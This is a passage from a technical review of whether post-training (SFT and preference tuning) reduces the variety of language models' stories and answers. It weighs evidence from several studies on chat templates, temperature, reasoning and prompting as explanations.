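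| 8B Tülu 3, final | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

SFT improved the stories and kept most of the differences between them. DPO improved them further but roughly halved the differences. DPO's two effects nearly cancel in the combined score, so that score alone doesn't show that the stories became much more alike.

Squaring the quality affects the results. With quality counted once, the 70B model scores lower after DPO than before any tuning, and the final 8B model only matches its base. Squaring would make sense if quality were the probability that a story is usable, because the square would then be the probability that both stories in a pair are usable, but quality here is a judge's rating.

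The result also depends on who did the tuning. Across all three prompt formats, the Tülu models beat their base models in 30 of 33 comparisons, but Meta's assistants scored below theirs in 10 of 12. The prompts may explain some of this difference. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of stories by Meta's 70B assistant at 0.36, below the base model's 0.41, which is hard to believe of a capable assistant. An unsuitable prompt format can lower a tuned model's scores in this way. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, gave base and tuned models the same plain-text prompts, and the tuned Qwen2.5 model translated and summarized worse than its base. They didn't score the quality of stories, because similarity to a single reference story is a poor measure of it.

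The raw story scores don't match the paper's summary either. Shypula and colleagues report that reinforcement learning versions beat SFT versions by 2.76 standard deviations, but in the raw scores they win only four of the nine comparisons. The effect from base to tuned models is about 0.9 when calculated from the raw scores, not the reported 1.50. The claim that tuned models supply more usable variety than base models is therefore fairly well supported for Tülu, but the claim that preference tuning adds to what SFT provides is not.

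One of the program scores is also puzzling. For the smallest Llama 2 model, 6.7% of programs were valid, yet the score for different valid programs is 10.2%. A simple count couldn't exceed the share of programs that were valid. The pairwise formula printed in the paper might explain the score, because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. By that formula, 32 identical working programs score 0, while 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones score 0.52. A version in the appendix scores any pair that includes a broken program as 0.

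### One judge for both scores

GPT-4.1 mini produced both halves of the story score, and Shypula and colleagues don't report checking either half against human readers. Because GPT-4.1 mini is a tuned model, it may give higher scores to the kind of prose that tuned models write, and any such bias would count twice in the combined score. In the follow-up experiment on creative writing, the quality rating also included originality and the avoidance of clichés, so quality and variety were not fully separate. On the other hand, incoherent stories could raise the base model's difference score.

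Automatic judges agree with people only moderately on this kind of writing. Padmakumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.53 for story endings and 0.61 for lines of poetry.

The programming experiment doesn't depend on a judge whose ratings might be unreliable, but its standard of quality is low, because a program that returns its input unchanged counts as valid. The experiment therefore shows how often models avoid errors more than how often they write useful programs.

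### A base model that has seen examples

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) counted valid answers with a program instead of a judge, and got a different result when the base models had examples to follow. The researchers wrote 22 tasks with many right answers and drew 100 answers to each from matched pairs of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average number of different valid answers out of 100.

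| Prompt | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

When the prompt only described the task, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid, and the tuned models gave more different valid answers. When the prompt also included examples, the base models gave more than twice as many different valid answers as the tuned models. So a base model may score low under a quality filter because it misinterprets the request, rather than because it can't produce many good answers. Shypula and colleagues also tried prompts with examples, but two examples lowered the 70B base model's story quality from 0.56 to 0.41, so their prompts may not have shown what the model could do.

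The checkable tasks are simpler than writing a story, and two answers counted as different even if they differed only in spelling. Sorensen and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 200 open-ended requests, half of them from NoveltyBench, using only Gemma. Each model answered four times, and an answer was valid if at least three of four annotators accepted it. Given four sample conversations, the base model gave valid answers more than 40% of the time. That was well below the tuned model's rate, but the base model still produced more distinct valid answers on both sets of requests.

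This is the most direct evidence against the reversal, because people decided which answers to count. But it comes from one model, and an acceptable answer is not necessarily good.

### How many drafts someone is willing to read

Which model looks better can also depend on how many outputs a person draws. Suppose a base model writes a good story 20% of the time, with 20 equally likely plots, and a tuned model writes one 90% of the time, with four equally likely plots. The expected number of different good plots is then as follows.

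| Stories drawn | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 32 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 12.7 | 4.0 |

Someone who wants a few ideas quickly is better off with the tuned model. Someone who can sort through a hundred drafts gets three times as many plots from the base model as from the tuned one, but has to discard about 80 of the drafts. A pairwise score doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how many stories are drawn. If a pair counts only when both stories are good and their plots differ, the base model scores 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038 and the tuned model scores 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.61.

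### Comparing at equal quality

Another approach is to hold quality fixed and see whether a gap in variety remains, and for maths it does. Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers to a set of school maths problems, and measured a mean distance of 0.135 for the Olmo 3 base model and 0.074 for the final Instruct model. Filtering out wrong answers lowered the base model's figure only from 0.172 to 0.135.

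For open-ended writing, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting only the outputs that are good enough. On requests from WildChat, Llama 3 8B gave 8.13 different kinds of answer out of ten before tuning and 2.58 after it, while the average score from a reward model rose from 1.28 to 7.62. The two sets of answers differ so much in quality that comparing their variety directly is of little use.

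Wang and colleagues therefore ran each model at a range of temperatures, plotted variety against quality and measured the area under the curve. For variety in meaning, the areas were almost equal, at 0.098 for the base model and 0.104 for the tuned one. For variety in wording, the tuned model was well ahead (0.269 against 0.098), but some of that lead came from long, poor text at high temperatures. The base model's two areas are identical to three decimal places, both here and in a second table, so one of them may be a mistake. Taken at face value, the results suggest that neither model alone combines quality and variety in meaning much better than the other.

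Combining the base and tuned models did better. In the best version, the base model chose the next word when it was uncertain, and the tuned model supplied punctuation and formatting. Four expert annotators compared this mixture's answers with answers from the tuned model that had nearly the same average reward (5.85 and 5.93). They judged the mixture's answers more varied for 79% of NoveltyBench requests and 64% of WildChat requests, although they often disagreed with each other.

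They also rated the mixture's answers higher for quality on NoveltyBench, at 4.04 out of 5 against 2.83 for the tuned model's. So the reward model had not really matched the two sets for quality. The tuned model had scored 7.62 in the earlier test, and the setting used here may have damaged its writing. A second comparison used the 70B version of Llama 3.1 and matched the mixture to the tuned model at a higher average reward of 8.08. About 15% of the mixture's pairs of answers had a similarity below 0.6, compared with 8% of the tuned model's.

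These results are evidence that tuned models could write more varied text without writing worse. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* supports this with a training experiment on tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. A story earned a reward for differing from the model's other stories only if it passed a quality threshold, so the model could not gain by writing strange but poor ones. This raised diversity scores by more than 9% on average compared with alternative methods, while preserving the stories' overall quality.

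## Whether prompts and sampling settings explain the loss

A tuned model that keeps writing the same story may still be able to write others. Tuning could have made other stories unlikely whatever the prompt, or only with the prompt format and sampling settings that people normally use with assistants. In the second case, changing the prompt or the settings should bring back much of the base model's variety.

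### The chat format

Assistants receive each request inside a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn and the answer begin. Models learn what follows these markers mainly from post-training examples, so the markers could cue the narrow range of answers in those examples.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* by giving five tuned models the same requests with and without their templates. Three of the nine tasks were story completion, with 512 prompts and ten answers to each at a temperature of 1. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table shows the mean embedding distance between stories for two of the tasks. ROCStories is a collection of very short stories.

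| | WritingPrompts, with → without template | ROCStories, with → without template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 → 0.42 | 0.19 → 0.38 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.39 → 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.21 → 0.47 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.26 → 0.37 |

Formatting the prompt as a conversation matters more than the exact markers used. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", still produced less varied answers than the bare request did. The model also matters. The Tülu checkpoint, which had not been through preference tuning, wrote more varied WritingPrompts stories with its template than any of the other four models did without theirs.

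Some of the extra variety may come from worse answers. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Tülu 3's SFT examples and tested it with and without the template. Without the template, the model solved 24% of school maths problems, down from 39%, and followed 16% of precise instructions, down from 31%. A reward model also gave higher scores to the answers written with the template. Without it, a tuned model may continue the request instead of answering it, as a base model may, and such text would count as varied.

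Another of their models avoids this problem. It was trained on the same examples without chat markers and was also tested with bare requests. Its answers scored higher for quality than the templated model's and were more varied on eight of the nine tasks. On WritingPrompts it was nearly as varied as the model that had lost its template (0.53 against 0.55), but on ROCStories it scored 0.40, much closer to the templated model's 0.36 than to 0.47, so Yun and colleagues' statement that it matched the model without its template does not hold there. Training without chat markers therefore seems to preserve some variety without lowering quality, though often less than removing the template from a finished model appears to restore.

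None of these diversity comparisons included a base model, so they can't tell us how much of the loss the template explains. Li and colleagues instead gave the OLMo base model the same instruction to continue the story that the tuned models received, but as plain text without chat markers. The figures below cover a matched set of stories, so they differ from the paper's main results.

| | Base, story only | Base, with instruction | SFT | Final |
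|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker*: unevenness of topic jumps | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
| *New Yorker*: conflict, surprise and curiosity (%) | 79.0 | 68.9 | 36.5 | 20.7 |
| *New Yorker*: style variance (human = 1) | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Tell Me A Story: style variance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar: style variance | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.33 |

The instruction did not make topic jumps more even, and it accounts for only a small part of the drop in strong emotion. It accounts for almost 90% of the drop in style variance on the *New Yorker* stories, but none of the drop on the other two collections. The control tested only the instruction, and the template might have narrowed the base model's output further. Fortier and colleagues found that a base model settled on one metaphor when the prompt began like an assistant's reply, so a conversational format can reduce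 variety even without post-training.

Two other results show that the chat format can't explain the whole loss. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that tuned models wrote less varied stories than their base models even when both received the same plain text. The SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo all used the same chat format, so the drop in variety between SFT and DPO must come from the change in weights. The chat format may still affect how large that drop is.

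### Temperature

At temperature T, the sampler raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more common.

In theory, raising the sampling temperature could completely undo typicality bias, the proposed effect of raters favouring familiar text. If preference tuning squared the odds between equally good answers, a temperature of 2 applied to whole answers would restore the original odds.

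But samplers apply temperature to each token separately, and the alternatives at each step include mistakes as well as the openings of other good stories. If each token had a 0.01% chance of being an out-of-place word, about 7% of 700-token stories would contain at least one. If a higher temperature raised the chance to 0.1%, about half would. Raising the temperature also does little where a model is almost certain of the next token. If a token has a probability of 99.9% and there is one alternative, a temperature of 2 lowers that probability only to about 97%.

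Thennal D K and Hatzel varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for the three tuned checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They used a small trained model to measure which of two stories was closer to a reference story, and counted how often the closer one came from the same checkpoint as the reference. As the temperature rose, this rate fell from 99.2% to 76.9% for the SFT checkpoint but hardly changed for the DPO and final checkpoints. Changing the cut-off for unlikely tokens had no consistent effect.

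This fits the idea that preference tuning leaves the model's probabilities too concentrated for temperature to matter, but the test is limited. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values sharpen them. The experiment therefore shows that the later checkpoints were already about as repetitive at 1.0 as at 0.2, but it does not show what happens above 1.0. Relative judgements could also miss an increase in variety that all three checkpoints shared. Comparisons with human stories partly address this problem, and even at 1.0 the judge rarely found a human story closer to one by the SFT version.

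Yun and colleagues found that higher temperatures increased variety with the chat template, but much less than without it. Neither study measured coherence at the different settings. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that higher temperatures reduce quality, since some of the variety in wording they measured at high temperatures came from long, poor text.

The base model's small response to temperature also suggests that temperature is not the main cause of the gap. In the Olmo 3 retest at temperature 1.0, the distance between the base model's stories rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. The distance between the assistants' stories would have to rise several times as much to catch up. Karouzos and colleagues, who didn't retest the assistants, cite *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) for the stronger claim that temperature cannot recover variety lost in training. In its subtitle, that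 paper recommends changing the loss, the function that training minimizes, when temperature fails.

It is also unclear whether other sampling methods would restore variety. Jiang and colleagues found repetition under min-p sampling and concluded that better solutions were needed in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p was a poor test. When they reanalyzed human ratings that min-p's developers had collected, min-p did no better than ordinary sampling for variety, quality or the balance between them, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

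### Answers without written reasoning

Olmo 3's Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning always led to the same plan, it could make their answers alike even though the models were capable of others. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, so that the model went straight to its answer.

| | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Wins, with → without reasoning |
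|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 97% → 93% |
| Contested values | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 94% → 89% |
| Reddit summaries | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% → 13% |
| CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% → 50% |
| XSum summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% → 74% |

The first three columns give mean embedding distance. The last column gives how often a judge preferred the output to the base model's or, in the last three rows, to a reference summary.

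For stories, the distance rose by 0.046, which closes about 13% of the gap to the base model. The effective number of stories rose from 2.6 to 2.8, compared with 6.9 for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reasoning imposes an implicit narrative template. If so, the template explains only a small part of the loss.

The paper states that suppressing the reasoning never recovered variety, but in its own results, the distance between Reddit summaries returned almost to the base model's level without it. The quality of these summaries fell sharply, and they beat the reference even less often than the base model's did (13% against 26%), so much of the recovered variety probably comes from bad summaries. Over the other 12 tasks, the average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning.

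This test is imperfect because a model trained to reason first may behave oddly when it can't. But the Instruct version, which never writes out its reasoning, produced stories about as similar to one another as the Think version's, so written reasoning is unlikely to be the main cause.

### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five other wordings of their request for a metaphor, all chosen in advance. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. Each model answered each version 50 times, so any variety among those 50 answers came from the model and not from changes in wording.

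All five alternatives increased the spread of the embeddings, and the poet version increased it most. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the answers spread in. With the poet version, it rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average for a single model's answers, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together. Longer answers can't explain this, since the poet version produced the shortest ones.

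The change in ideas was much smaller. When a language model labelled the answers by their core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet version, which is not statistically significant. The most common idea's share of the answers the labeller could classify fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest versions, but the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The unclassified answers might contain unusual ideas or muddled ones, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't assess their quality.

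In experiments by Yun and colleagues, asking for creativity had little effect on a Llama model's WritingPrompts stories. With the chat template, the request raised the distance between stories from 0.33 to 0.34, whereas removing the template raised it to 0.48. The request increased variety more in travel recommendations, but it made book recommendations less varied.

### Several answers at once

A model can avoid repeating itself if it sees its earlier answers. Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4o's product ideas were much more varied when it generated them in batches of 100 than in separate sessions.

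Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version called verbalized sampling. The model gives several answers with a probability for each, and the user or a program draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, where the model might assign one joke a probability of 0.35 and another 0.25. Tuning may have made the model usually tell the same joke when asked for one, but when asked for five it has to give several, even if it usually gives the same list.

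The stated probabilities may not add much. Liu and colleagues tested the method on simple questions with many valid answers and measured the share of those answers a model covered in up to 50 responses.

| | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a list | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Plain request in the system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

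Moving the request to the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that come before the user's message, reduced coverage for both models. Adding probabilities sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from asking for a list. The questions had known answers, though, and the comparison might differ for jokes or stories.

Lists have worked less well for whole stories. Thennal D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing a story for the same premise, showing each model all the earlier stories and telling it to make its own as different as possible. Each model's stories became somewhat less alike, but they still resembled other models' stories far more than they resembled human ones.

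Only Springer and colleagues directly compared base models with tuned models asked to brainstorm first or to write several stories in a row. Both requests made the tuned models' stories more varied, but still less varied than the base models' stories. They conclude that asking for one answer at a time does not fully explain the loss.

### Is the loss in the weights?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights, while Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that prompting reliably increases measured variety. Both can be true because the weights determine how a model answers every prompt. For example, training can make a river the usual metaphor for time after a plain request but leave other images fairly likely after a different request. The loss would then be in the weights, but a new prompt could still reverse part of it.

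The two papers do conflict on whether changing how people use a finished model is enough to restore variety. Karouzos and colleagues say that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their experiments don't establish this, because they removed the reasoning from the Think models and changed the temperature of the base model but didn't try different prompt wording or ask for several answers at once. Their narrower claim, that switching off reasoning doesn't fix the collapse, has much better support.

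Schaeffer and colleagues show that the same weights can produce more varied text than they do in response to a plain request. This answers Jiang and colleagues, who had rejected changes at the time of use after testing only a sampler. But Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that prompting restores the variety that tuning removed, because it included no base models and found no clear increase in the number of ideas.

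Researchers still dispute whether any prompt can make a tuned model as varied as its base model without making its answers worse. Springer and colleagues' results suggest that the obvious prompts can't do this for stories. Product ideas may be easier, since Deng and colleagues found prompts that made GPT-4o's pool of ideas broader than people's. But GPT-4o's base model isn't public, so outside researchers can't measure how varied it was before tuning.
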